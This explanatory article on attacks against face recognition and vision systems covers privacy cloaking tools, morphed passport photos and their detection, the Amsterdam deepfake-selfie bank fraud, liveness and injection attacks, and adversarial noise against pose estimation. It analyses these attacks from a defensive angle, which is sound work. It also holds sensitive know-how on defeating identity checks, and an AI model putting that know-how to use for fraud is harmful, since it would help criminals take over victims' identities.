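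Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to updates of the commercial services, but they could not rerun the older versions to confirm this. They also used Fawkes at its middle setting, whereas Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used the strongest. Sample images from four other tools all stayed above the Face++ threshold, but the researchers had cropped those images from published papers, a weaker test than running the tools.

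Many newer tools are tested in a way that doesn't show whether an altered photo still identifies the user. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) tested photos on Face++ and Tencent, and *Flux-Guard* (2026) used Face++ and Aliyun. Both treat higher similarity to a chosen target person as better protection. That measures impersonation, but a user who wants privacy needs dodging, which means no longer matching their own photos. If Anna's and Ben's templates are at right angles, an altered photo of Anna whose template is halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. At a threshold of 0.45, the photo matches both Ben and Anna. A convincing test would also report similarity to the user's own unaltered photos.

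PerceptFace, the alternative that Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the face with a synthetic one that looks similar to people but has a different identity for the software. Fawkes limits the visible change and then seeks as much privacy as that allows. PerceptFace reverses the priorities:

maximise S(x̂, x) subject to cos(f(x̂), f(x)) < τ

where x̂ is the new face, S measures how similar the two faces look to a person, and f computes the embedding. Friends are supposed to recognise the user from hair, clothes, build and the occasion, along with the general look of the face. Wang and colleagues argue that retraining can't recover an identity that the picture no longer contains. That is a better answer to the problem of later models than a faint perturbation, but the tool measures identity with an existing ArcFace network and deliberately keeps the face looking familiar. A future model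 might find useful information in what remains. The researchers also exclude identification from clothing or location, the same kind of clue that they expect friends to use.

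## Passport photos that match two people

A morph is a face image blended from two people so that it matches both. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) describes an attack on passports that uses morphs. It opens with the story of a criminal who wants to fly abroad but would be caught if he showed his own passport, so he calls a friend for help.

A criminal's friend, who has no police record, applies for a passport in his own name and submits a photo that blends both their faces. The clerk sees that the photo resembles the applicant, and the office issues the passport. Because the document is genuine, checks for forged paper, printing or chip data find nothing wrong. At an automated border gate, software compares a live picture of the traveller with the photo stored in the passport (Ferrara and Franco, 2022). If the blend is similar enough to both men, either can pass,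 and the criminal travels under a name that is on no watchlist.

Blending two faces takes little skill. Phone apps and desktop programs can do it, and some are free, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance for passport offices and border agencies. The choice of whose faces to blend matters more. An alert official would probably notice a blend of a man and a woman, but a blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is much harder to spot, and a blend of siblings is harder still.

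### Why a blend matches both people

A morph works for the same reason that Anna's altered photo matched both her and Ben. Suppose Clara is the accomplice and Dina the wanted traveller. If the embedding of the morph, m, lies halfway between their templates, c and d, then

cos(m, c) = cos(m, d) = √((1 + cos(c, d)) / 2)

which is again 0.71 if the templates are at right angles, so the morph clears a threshold of 0.45 with both women although they do not match each other. The gate compares the morph with a new photo, which lowers the score. Suppose a live photo of Dina scores 0.70 against an ordinary passport photo of her and 0 against one of Clara. Against the morph it scores 0.70 ÷ √2, or about 0.49. If Clara's live photo behaves the same way, both women get through. Real software blends pixels, not embeddings, so the result rarely lands exactly halfway, and some morphs match only one contributor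 or neither.

A more accurate matcher gives higher scores to two photos of the same person, even when age, lighting and pose differ. If Dina's live photo scored 0.90 against an ordinary photo of her, her score against the morph would also rise, to 0.64. The border agency could raise the threshold to 0.75, which would stop the morph and still admit an honest traveller who scores 0.90. But some honest travellers score lower, especially with a passport photo nearly ten years old, and Ngan and Grother note that busy gates generally run at settings that minimise false rejections.

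The usual measure of the problem is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match all their contributors. For M morphs of two people each, it is

MMPMR = (1/M) Σₘ [ min(sₘ₁, sₘ₂) > τ ]

where sₘ₁ and sₘ₂ are the scores of the two contributors against morph m, τ is the threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Taking the lower score means that a morph counts only if both people match it. The table shows results that Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) presented in *FRVT MORPH*, with every threshold set to accept one impostor pair in 10,000.

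| Matcher | Honest pairs rejected | Morphs that match both people (MMPMR) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercore | Under 1% | 24% |
| A general-purpose matcher | 1.2% | 39% |
| Tinkoff | 2.4% | 11% |
| A matcher designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% |

The matcher designed to resist morphs would reject about 1,120 of every 10,000 honest travellers, which no airport would tolerate. At a May 2026 workshop, Ngan showed that five leading developers had greatly reduced their ordinary errors over seven years but had reduced their vulnerability to morphs only slightly, if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. NIST hopes that work on telling twins apart will also solve the morphing problem, presumably because a matcher that can separate twins would require a closer resemblance than a blended photo has to either person.

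A single MMPMR figure does not show how reliably a given morph works. A traveller may face a different matcher at each airport, and a gate may take several pictures. A 2025 ISO/IEC standard, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks*, therefore describes a table called morphing attack potential, which records how many matchers a morph fools and on how many live photos. Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets* reports a test of this kind in which 85% of morphs fooled at least one of four matchers on at least one photo, and more than a quarter fooled all four on every photo. A criminal who could test several morphs in advance would pick one that fooled all four every time.

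### Two ways to detect a morph

Single-image detection checks only the suspect photo for traces of blending. Some traces are visible, such as smudges around the iris and nostrils or uneven skin texture. Others are statistical. The biometrics researcher Christoph Busch explains in Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* that every camera leaves its own noise pattern, so a photo blended from two cameras' pictures contains a mixture of both patterns.

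Retouching the picture removes some of these traces, as does printing and scanning it, which is routine in countries that take applications by post. When Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) tested scanned photos for *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, most detectors labelled nearly all of them as morphs, including the genuine ones.

Differential detection compares the suspect photo with a second one known to be genuine, such as the picture taken at a border gate. Many detectors compute an embedding of each photo and examine the difference between the two embeddings. Others use "demorphing", which subtracts the live face from the passport photo and checks whether the remainder belongs to someone else. In the example above, √2·m − d leaves c, Clara's template.

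NIST tests both kinds of detector on photos that it withholds from developers. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs, with a false detection rate of 1%, when they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, their detection rate could fall to well below 40%. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90% of morphs, whatever the software. In May 2026, Ngan again reported about 72% for a leading differential detector, with a false detection rate of 1%.

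Single-image detectors fail on morphs made with unfamiliar software because they learn the traces that particular programs leave. Differential detectors rely mainly on identity, and any useful morph has to contain a second person's identity, however the morph was made.

Detectors improved fastest between 2019 and 2022. In September 2019, at a 1% false detection rate, no detector in NIST's test caught any of the 323 high-quality morphs that people had made by hand. By November 2022 the best differential detector caught 64.3% of them, and between 64% and 91% across the different types of morph. The 2025 range of 72% to 90% is only a modest gain, though NIST has been adding newer kinds of morph to the test.

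Newer research detectors use models trained on both images and text. *XSA-MAD* (Jin, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 2.92% on one family of AI-generated morphs, meaning that at one setting the detector misses 2.92% of morphs and wrongly flags the same share of genuine photos. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Ramachandra and Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o on pairs of photos. The model missed 70% of the morphs with a hand-written prompt. The best of 50 machine-written prompts reduced that to 19.17%, with no false alarms.

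These figures imply 120 morphs and only 40 genuine pairs. A detector that wrongly flags 7% of genuine pairs in the long run would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of these 40. All 23 missed morphs were made by landmark-based blending, the oldest of the three techniques in the test, which lines up points such as the corners of the eyes and then mixes the pixels. A detector that catches morphs made with the newest techniques can therefore still miss those made with an older one.

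### One false alarm in a hundred

Suppose a passport office receives 10,000 honest applications and ten morphs. At a 1% false detection rate, it would flag about 100 of the honest applications. For first-time applicants, the office usually has no trusted photo, so it must use single-image detection. If the detector wasn't trained on morphs made with the same software, it would catch fewer than four of the ten, and more than 96% of the flagged applicants would be honest. With a trusted photo and a good differential detector, the office would catch seven to nine morphs, but more than 90% of the flagged applicants would still be honest.

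Ten is an assumed number, since nobody knows how common morphs are. If one photo in 10,000 is a morph, reviewers would investigate a hundred honest people for each morph they had a chance of finding, and they might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

A stricter detector setting gives the passport office fewer false alarms to check. NIST's *FATE MORPH* results page, updated in January 2026, compares detectors at a false detection rate of 0.3%, or 30 false alarms per 10,000 honest applications. A rate of 0.1% would produce only ten, but in 2022 the best differential detector missed every morph at that setting.

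Ngan and Grother advise an office that expects few morphs to choose the threshold based on how many false alarms its staff can investigate each day. After an alarm, reviewers look for visible traces of morphing, read the data stored in the image file, and compare the photo with any earlier photos of the same applicant. Renewals are much easier to check than first applications because those earlier photos make differential detection possible. The office can also search its whole database for matches. An honest renewal photo should match the applicant's old photos with a very high score, while a morph's score tends to be high but noticeably lower. This search did not work for new applicants in NIST's 2022 trial, when neither contributor was in the database.

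At a border gate, false alarms from the morph detector add to the false rejections from the matcher. One option in the guidance is to make the matcher slightly less strict, at the risk of admitting more impostors. That would also let more morphs match both contributors, so an agency would need to measure whether the detector catches more morphs than the looser threshold lets in. In May 2026 Ngan suggested a safer start: running detectors in the background and investigating afterwards whether the flagged photos were morphs.

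People are an unreliable fallback. In a study by David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde, untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as photos of the fraudster, and telling them about morphs improved this by only 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. But the EU research project iMARS, which ran from 2020 to 2024, found that training significantly reduces errors, writes Ong-de Jong (2025), of the Dutch interior ministry, in *The iMARS Project*. The results may differ because practical exercises teach more than a short explanation does. iMARS also found that algorithms outperform human observers.

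### Cases at airports and passport offices

In 2018, German activists obtained an authentic German passport with a photo that blended the face of one of their members with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief (Busch, 2022, *Face Image Morphing*). They did it to make a point, but it showed that a passport office would accept a morphed photo.

Smugglers had made a business of morphed passport photos by 2020. Slovenian police reported in September 2021 that officers at Ljubljana airport had found more than 40 morphing cases in 12 months. Albanian citizens were using Slovenian passports to travel via Vienna and Warsaw to Canada, where they hoped to claim refugee status. They paid between €15,000 and €30,000, according to a Slovenian interior ministry official quoted in Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving*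 (2022). In the first known group, several passengers on one flight had already passed through electronic gates when a Polish border guard caught one of them.

Border inspectors around Europe have found more than 1,000 morphed passports, according to Science Norway. This is a minimum and a poor guide to the real number, because a successful morph leaves no record of anything unusual. Ngan and Grother write that the known cases were found during ordinary border and immigration work, so the count depends on how alert officers were as well as how many morphs they encountered.

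### Taking the photo in person

The attack depends on applicants supplying their own photos. If a trained official takes the picture and sends it straight to the issuing agency, a practice called live enrolment, the accomplice cannot submit a blend. Ngan and Grother call this one of the most effective defences. Unlike any single-image detector, it works equally well against previously unseen morphing software. Norway and Sweden were using live enrolment in 2022, and Germany planned to follow in 2025.

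Supervised photos would mainly burden applicants, some of whom would have to travel a long way. NIST's guidance gives no price, but an office with 10,000 applications would need 10,000 supervised photos, whereas a detector that flags 1% of them would create about 100 investigations. Where applicants already come in to give fingerprints, the extra burden is a camera and a few minutes. Elsewhere, an agency could summon only the people whom a detector flags. This would require far fewer supervised photos, but the agency would still issue passports to everyone whose morph the detector missed.

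Certified photographers in post offices or town halls would shorten applicants' journeys, but they would need to send the picture directly to the agency and not hand it to the applicant. An unattended photo booth is less secure because someone could hold a tablet showing a morph up to the lens, so it needs a check for presentation attacks. The iMARS recommendations advise against enrolment by mobile phone until the technology is mature.

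Live enrolment also takes years to reach its full effect. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* points out that many countries issue passports valid for ten years. A morph accepted the day before a country changes its rules could therefore work for the next decade. Border gates also have to read passports from countries that still let applicants send in their own photos. Differential detection at the border is the better tool for both kinds of passport, since the gate already takes a trusted photo of every traveller.

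## Deepfake selfies used to open bank accounts

A bank that signs up customers on their phones has no trusted photo of them, so it compares two pictures the applicant supplies, one of an identity document and one of the applicant's face. In 2025, a man in Amsterdam sent ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, other people's identity documents with selfies altered to match, and the bank opened 47 accounts. When a criminal travels on a morphed passport, by contrast, the altered picture is in the document and the camera at the passport gate photographs a real face.

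### From a flat advert to a prison sentence

Some of the documents came from social media and others from people looking for housing, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*. An advert on Marktplaats, a Dutch site for private sales, offered a flat in Amsterdam, and anyone who enquired had to send a copy of an identity document. iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, writes that the flat did not exist and that some of the victims also sent pay slips.

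To open an account, an applicant had to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and software compared the two faces. The man submitted pictures of his own face, edited to resemble the person on each document. The bank then posted a debit card for each new account, according to *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an analysis by Brightside, a company that sells security training. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), which summarises a story in the newspaper De Stentor, reports that criminals used the accounts for bank helpdesk fraud, among other things. In this type of fraud, a caller poses as a bank employee and persuades the victim to transfer money.

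The scheme ran for months, until one application paired a woman's document with a selfie that plainly showed a man. The software accepted the pair, but Brightside writes that a human reviewer noticed the mismatch, and the bank's investigation uncovered the other accounts. Border police later stopped the man behind the scheme with envelopes of debit cards and PINs and dozens of fake identity documents. They also found ChatGPT conversations in which he asked how to get past the bank's checks. He made the pictures with separate face-swap software.

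In court he denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had produced the images by controlling his computer remotely. He suggested that the original photos had reached his phone through links on Telegram.

In March 2026, prosecutors put the number of accounts at 46 and asked for 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, plus €6,240 in compensation for the bank. The court first ordered further investigation, then imposed the requested prison sentence on 17 June. The Dutch broadcaster NOS reported 47 accounts, as summarised in Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). The compensation had risen to more than €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

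### Which check each attack defeats

A bank may run three checks on the pictures a new customer submits online. A document check looks for signs of forgery in the passport or identity card. A face match compares the photo on the document with the selfie. Liveness detection, also called presentation attack detection (PAD), tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.

The Amsterdam documents belonged to real people, so a forgery check had little to detect. The face match failed for the same reason it fails with passport morphs. Suppose an honest customer's selfie scores 0.70 against their passport photo, and the bank's threshold is 0.45. The fraudster's unaltered face would score close to 0 against a stranger's passport photo, but a selfie whose embedding lies halfway between the two would score about 0.71. This is slightly higher than the honest customer's score because the fraudster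 can work from the passport photo itself, whereas an honest customer's selfie differs from it in age, lighting and pose. Raising the threshold enough to reject his selfie would therefore also reject honest customers.

He also had an easier task than the passport criminals, whose morphed photo has to match two people. The selfie has to match only the photo on the document, and the bank has nothing else to compare it with.

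The table shows which checks can stop four kinds of attack. The last column refers to checks that the selfie came directly from a real camera.

| Attack | Document check | Face match | Liveness detection | Camera check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real document, fraudster's unaltered selfie | Misses it | Can stop it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Real document, victim's photo held up to the camera | Misses it | Misses it | Can stop it | Misses it |
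| Real document, altered selfie fed into the software | Misses it | Misses it | May miss it | Can stop it |
| Document altered to show the fraudster, live selfie | Can stop it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A case in Hong Kong seems to belong in the last row. In April 2025, police there arrested eight people over 44 bank account applications made with 21 stolen identity cards. About 30 of the applications (68%) succeeded. iProov says the technique was the same one used against ABN AMRO, but it also says the group merged their own faces onto the photos from the stolen cards. If so, a member of the group could pass any liveness check with a genuine selfie, and the bank's best chance of catching the fraud was to notice the altered document.

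iProov and Brightside both plausibly blame the Amsterdam fraud on weak or missing liveness detection, but they acknowledge that public reports do not show how the altered selfies reached the bank. The fraudster could have held them up to the camera, uploaded them as files or fed them into the app, and a liveness check that stops one of these methods may miss another.

### Presentation and injection attacks

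In a presentation attack, the camera works normally, but anything the attacker puts in front of it leaves traces in the image. Paper is flat and has edges, a screen produces glare and a faint grid of pixels, and a mask reflects light differently from skin. A liveness detector learns to recognise these traces from examples of real faces and attacks.

In an injection attack, the attacker might use a program that the phone or computer treats as a camera, or alter the data on its way to the bank. A liveness detector trained to spot traces of paper, screens or masks may miss the attack because none of these is in front of the lens. It could still catch a crude deepfake if its developers had also trained it to recognise signs of image editing, but its results against masks don't show how often it would.

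Developers divide liveness checks into active ones, which require the user to do something, such as turn their head, and passive ones, which analyse an ordinary selfie. Asking for a movement stops an attacker who has only a still photo, and making the request unpredictable also stops most recordings. Active checks offer less protection against live face-swapping software, because the attacker can turn his own head while the software puts the victim's face over his.

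Injection is also easier to repeat. A fraudster using realistic masks has to make one for each victim, while software can generate another face at almost no cost. People who could not build these tools can buy them. According to MIT Technology Review reporting cited by Brightside, sellers on roughly two dozen Telegram channels offered stolen biometric data, deepfake generators and software for feeding false video into liveness checks, and named well-known banks and exchanges as targets.

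### How often liveness detection fails

Two error rates describe a liveness check:

APCER = attacks accepted as live ÷ all attacks presented

BPCER = honest attempts refused ÷ all honest attempts

APCER is the attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER is the bona fide presentation classification error rate. Making a check stricter usually lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER, so neither rate is very informative without the other. For example, a system that refused everybody would have an APCER of 0% but a BPCER of 100%.

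An overall APCER can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system stops every printed photo and screen but accepts one type of mask 30% of the time. If that mask accounts for a tenth of the test, the overall APCER is 3%. An attacker who discovers the weakness will use only the mask and succeed at ten times the overall rate.

The US Department of Homeland Security compared commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, run with the Transportation Security Administration and NIST, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. The organisers set a minimum standard, or threshold, and a stricter goal for each measure. The company Facephi, which took part in an earlier Homeland Security test, describes three classes of attack. Class A consists of prints and images on screens, class B of paper masks and video playback, and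 class C of sophisticated attacks that need specialised hardware and considerable money.

The liveness results, published in 2026, cover six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that eight of the passive systems met the minimum standard for honest users, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. Three of the active systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks and two met the minimum for honest users, but only one met every minimum standard.

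The next table applies the error rates of three of the better systems to 10,000 honest users and 100 attacks.

| System | Type | BPCER | APCER | Honest users refused | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 480 | About 3 |
| Identy.io | Active | 6% | 0% | 600 | 0 |
| Paravision | Passive | About 0.5% | 1.7% | About 50 | About 2 |

Idemia's system would stop about 97 of the 100 attacks and refuse 480 honest people, so 83% of the applicants it refused would be honest. With ten attacks instead of 100, that share would rise to 98%. A bank could ask refused applicants to try again or visit a branch. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its product had met "100% of all performance thresholds", which is true but easy to misread as a claim about accuracy.

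The APCER also applies to a single attempt. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts against Idemia's system, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.967²⁰, or 49%. Real attempts are not independent, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again, but an attacker with many stolen identities can use a different mask for each one. Limiting attempts per person does little to stop this unless the bank can tell that the same person is making them.

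Identy.io's system let through 0% of the attacks in the test, but some attacks could still succeed. A system that stops 100 out of 100 attacks could have a true error rate as high as about 3%. The result is still impressive, and the system exceeded the 5% limit on refusing honest users by only one percentage point.

Paravision reports that the next-best passive system had an attack error rate eight times its own, which would be about 14%. The company also advertises its check as about ten times faster than the best active one, at 2.3 seconds against 23. The speed comparison is less fair, because the organisers timed the whole transaction for active systems but only the processing for passive ones, which leaves out the time a user spends lining up and taking the selfie.

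Before the rally, buyers relied largely on certificates from testing laboratories such as iBeta. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* calls the rally the first open, head-to-head test of leading products and the better guide for buyers. Paravision did well in the rally and so has an obvious interest in this view, but the argument is sound, because a certificate shows that a product passed, not how much better or worse it is than its competitors under the same conditions.

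This part of the rally tested only presentation attacks, so these liveness results don't measure how the systems would handle injected images. A bank that bought the best product in the table could still be vulnerable to injection attacks.

### Face matching and document checks in the same tests

The rally tested the other two checks separately. In the face matching test, companies submitted 16 systems to compare selfies with photos on identity documents. Ten met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems rejected more than half of the pairs that showed the same person. Some systems had trouble finding and cropping the small face photo on the document, a step that comes before the comparison.

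Impostors who were demographically similar to the document holder were much harder to reject. For the median system, they produced 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 systems kept the false match rate acceptable. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reported that only Paravision's system kept the rate below one in 10,000. Testing with similar people is more realistic, because a fraudster with many stolen documents can choose those whose holders resemble him.

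Even so, good face matchers make it hard to succeed without altering the selfie. Shufti, another company that met all the goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between demographically similar people, or one in 5,000. At that rate, a man who tried his own face against 47 such documents would have less than a 1% chance of matching any of them. This may help explain why fraudsters use face-swap software, and the false match rate doesn't measure their chances when they do.

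Document checks did much worse. Homeland Security tested seven systems on identity documents from Maryland and California and on fakes that its own investigators' laboratory helped supply. Five systems accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only one system met the minimum standard on both measures. Another rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes.

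In the strangest result, one system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents but accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it accepted fakes at more than three times the rate of genuine documents. Such a system would be useless to a bank, whether the bank prioritized convenience or security. The result suggests a fault in the software or its configuration more than a cautious design.

These weaknesses matter most for fraud of the Hong Kong type, where the document is the altered part. They also show why a bank can't estimate its security by multiplying the error rates of its three checks. Suppose it combined the document check that accepts 13.8% of fakes, a face matcher that accepts one similar impostor in 5,000, and Idemia's liveness detection:

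0.138 × 0.0002 × 0.033 ≈ 0.0000009

The apparent chance of passing all three checks, less than one in a million, doesn't apply to someone who has a real document and alters the selfie. The document passes the first check and the altered selfie passes the second, which leaves only liveness detection. Its APCER is one in 30 for presentation attacks and unknown for injection attacks.

By contrast, each added check makes an honest customer more likely to be rejected. If the document check wrongly rejects 0.6% of honest applicants, the face matcher 0.68% (the upper limit that Shufti reported) and the liveness check 4.8%, about 6% fail at least one check. Adding more checks of the same kind can therefore annoy many customers without hindering a well-prepared fraudster much.

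### Defences against injection

Since an injected picture can look perfect, the most direct defence is to check where it came from. A bank's app can use security hardware in the phone to sign the data it sends, so the bank's server can verify that the data came from a genuine copy of the app on a recognised device. The server can also detect any change made to the picture after the app signs it. However, if an attacker changes the picture before then, the signature will still be valid.

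Device checks look for signs of tampering, such as an altered operating system, a program that imitates a phone, or a camera that exists only in software. Attackers can disguise these signs, so the checks need regular updates. The checks also flag some honest users who have modified their phones for other reasons. They are less effective when a bank accepts applications through a web browser, because a website can access much less information about a device than an installed app can.

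Another defence is to issue a random challenge, so that an attacker cannot prepare the correct video in advance. iProov recommends a challenge that works only once and requires no action from the user. A phone could light the face with an unpredictable sequence of colours from its screen while the software checks that the reflections change to match. An earlier recording would show the wrong colours. A live face swap would have to add convincing reflections within a fraction of a second, which is harder than following a turn of the head but not impossible. iProov sells a product of this kind and publishes no error rates with its advice.

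None of these defences stop ordinary presentation attacks. If someone uses an untampered phone to film a deepfake playing on a good screen, the camera is real, the signature is valid, and the device check finds no tampering. A bank therefore needs both liveness detection and injection defences.

Standards bodies have begun to treat injection as a separate problem. According to iProov, the 2025 edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) made detecting injection attacks mandatory at higher assurance levels. The guidelines' rules on authenticating the sensor or device and protecting the channel also help guard against injection when a central server compares the faces. Dutch banks are not required to follow the guidelines but can choose to.

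The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 covers how to test resistance to injection, and ISO has been working on an international standard. iProov advises buyers to demand the specification's "High" level and treats claims without independent testing as marketing. iProov is an interested party, but the advice is good because the certificates and rally results for liveness do not measure resistance to injection. An injection certificate would still cover only the attacks that the laboratory tried.

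Nobody has a reliable count of injection attacks. iProov reports that those on iPhones and other iOS devices rose by 1,151% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. iProov counts only attacks it detected, so the figure also depends on how many customers it had, how much traffic it checked and how well its software detected attacks. The percentage also doesn't show how many attacks there were, since it could describe a rise from about 8 to 100 or from about 8,000 to 100,000. Brightside, which cites similar figures, warns that most of them come from companies that sell deepfake detection and that their methods are not comparable. None of these figures include successful attacks that nobody noticed.

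### Evidence from outside the selfie

A bank's app can also read the chip in passports and many identity cards. The chip stores the holder's photo with a digital signature from the issuing state, which a face-swap program cannot produce. Reading it would obstruct the Amsterdam method, because a scan from a flat advert does not include the chip. It would also obstruct the alteration of document photos described in Hong Kong, because replacing the photo on the chip would invalidate the signature. It would not stop a thief who has the physical document and a convincing deepfake of its owner.

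When ABN AMRO introduced sign-up by smartphone, it required an identity document, a selfie and a payment of one cent through iDEAL, a Dutch online payment system, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. An applicant needs access to an existing bank account to make the payment. If the bank compares the name on that account with the name on the document, a fraudster must already control an account in the victim's name. Reports of the Amsterdam fraud do not mention such a payment, so the bank may have dropped the requirement by 2025 or the man may have found a way around it.

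The selfies could also have given him away if the bank had compared them with each other. Suppose each one was halfway between his face and a different victim's, and all the faces had templates at right angles. For two selfies with embeddings s₁ and s₂,

cos(s₁, s₂) = ½

because half of each comes from the same man. If two ordinary photos of him would score 0.70 against each other, this falls to 0.35. That is below the threshold of 0.45 for declaring a match, but far above the score of about 0 for two strangers. One such pair proves little, since relatives also resemble each other and a large bank would find many similar faces by chance. Dozens of new accounts whose owners all resembled each other to the same degree would be much harder to explain, especially if the bank had also sent their debit cards to the same few addresses.

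## Altered video against pose estimation and action recognition

Some vision systems analyse how people move rather than who they are. A fall alarm in a care home detects when a resident falls, a driver monitor checks whether the driver is holding a phone, and video anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour in security footage. Many of these systems estimate a person's skeleton and then use it to classify the action, so an attacker can interfere with either step. In one example from *Bones of Contention* (Cao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), altered skeletons caused a recogniser to misclassify falling and sitting on the floor as harmless gestures, such as playing with a phone.

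An attacker can hide a fall more easily than fake one, because any label that doesn't trigger the alarm will hide it, while a false alarm requires one particular label. Most published success rates count any wrong label as a successful attack, which can overstate the danger, since a fall relabelled as "staggering" might still alert a nurse.

### Measuring the error in a skeleton

The overlap between boxes, which researchers use to judge object detectors, is a poor measure for poses. A wrist can move across the chest without changing the box around the body. Object keypoint similarity (OKS) compares two skeletons joint by joint instead:

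OKS(P, Q) = Σᵢ mᵢ · exp(−‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖² / (2s²κᵢ²)) / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the positions of joint i in the two skeletons, and mᵢ is 1 if the joint is visible in the reference skeleton and 0 otherwise. The body's scale in the image is s, and κᵢ sets the tolerance for joint i. The tolerance is larger for hips, which are hard to locate exactly, than for eyes.

Suppose the body scale is 100 pixels and the joint constant is 0.1, so that 2s²κ² is 200. A joint displaced by 10 pixels scores exp(−100/200), or about 0.61, and one displaced by 20 pixels scores exp(−400/200), or about 0.14. If one of 13 visible joints moves by 20 pixels and the rest stay in place, the skeleton still scores 0.93. That displacement could matter a great deal if the joint is the wrist that distinguishes drinking from making a phone call.

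### Noise that displaces joints

*A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (Mroczek and Kepski, 2026) describes an attack on video frames guided by OKS. The attacker submits a frame and sees only the joints the model returns, not its weights or confidence scores.

The search begins with strong random noise that spoils the pose estimate. In each round, the program tries several random variations of equal strength and keeps the one whose skeleton has the lowest OKS with the clean frame's skeleton. The score also gives a small weight to similarity with the previous frame's clean skeleton. The program reuses the noise as a starting point for the next frame, which keeps the attack consistent over time and saves queries.

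The researchers tested four pose estimators on a sample from Penn Action, a collection of 2,326 sports videos showing 15 actions. Two, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, are top-down systems, which rely on a separate person detector. The other two, YOLO-Pose S and M, find people and joints in one pass. A separate model, PoseC3D, then labelled the action from the estimated joints. The table compares the attack with random noise given the same number of queries and the same limit on pixel changes.

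| Pose estimator | Fall in OKS under attack | Action accuracy, clean video | Action accuracy, random noise | Action accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.132 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.149 | 73.5% | 72.4% | 66.3% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 0.080 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 0.115 | 71.7% | 65.3% | 57.9% |

The attack lowered action accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points. For the two top-down systems, random noise lowered accuracy by only about one point, so the search caused nearly all of the loss. For YOLO-Pose M, random noise accounted for 4.3 of the 6.9 points lost. OKS is an imperfect predictor of the final label, since MobileNetV2 had the largest fall in OKS but YOLO-Pose S had by far the largest fall in accuracy.

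Many of the clips that changed label were already difficult. With MobileNetV2, their average OKS before the attack was 0.47, compared with 0.76 for the clips that kept their label. PoseC3D had also not been trained on Penn Action, so the researchers had to map its labels onto the dataset's 15 actions. A recogniser trained for the task might be harder to fool.

Much of the damage to the top-down systems came through the person detector. When Mroczek and Kepski supplied the pose estimators with the boxes found in the clean frames, the attack lowered OKS by 0.054 instead of 0.132 for ResNet-50 and by 0.085 instead of 0.149 for MobileNetV2. Under attack, the average number of lost detections per video rose from about 5 to 16 for ResNet-50 and from about 9 to 22 for MobileNetV2. A more robust person detector would therefore protect these pose estimators, but only partly, since OKS still fell when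 they used the clean-frame boxes.

The attack needs up to 902 queries per frame. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second clip could take 270,600 queries, or about four and a half minutes at 1,000 queries a second. That is feasible for a recording but not for live video. The reported image quality implies a typical change of about 8 levels on the 255-level scale, and the altered frames scored about 0.7 on structural similarity, where identical images score 1. Someone comparing the altered frames with the originals would probably notice the grain.

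### Keeping an altered skeleton plausible

An attacker who can reach the skeleton data has far fewer numbers to change than one who alters the video. Cao and colleagues describe systems in which a local device extracts the skeleton and sends it to a cloud server for recognition. Sending skeletons saves storage and reveals less about people than sending video. But someone who intercepts the data can change the joint coordinates directly, without fooling a pose estimator.

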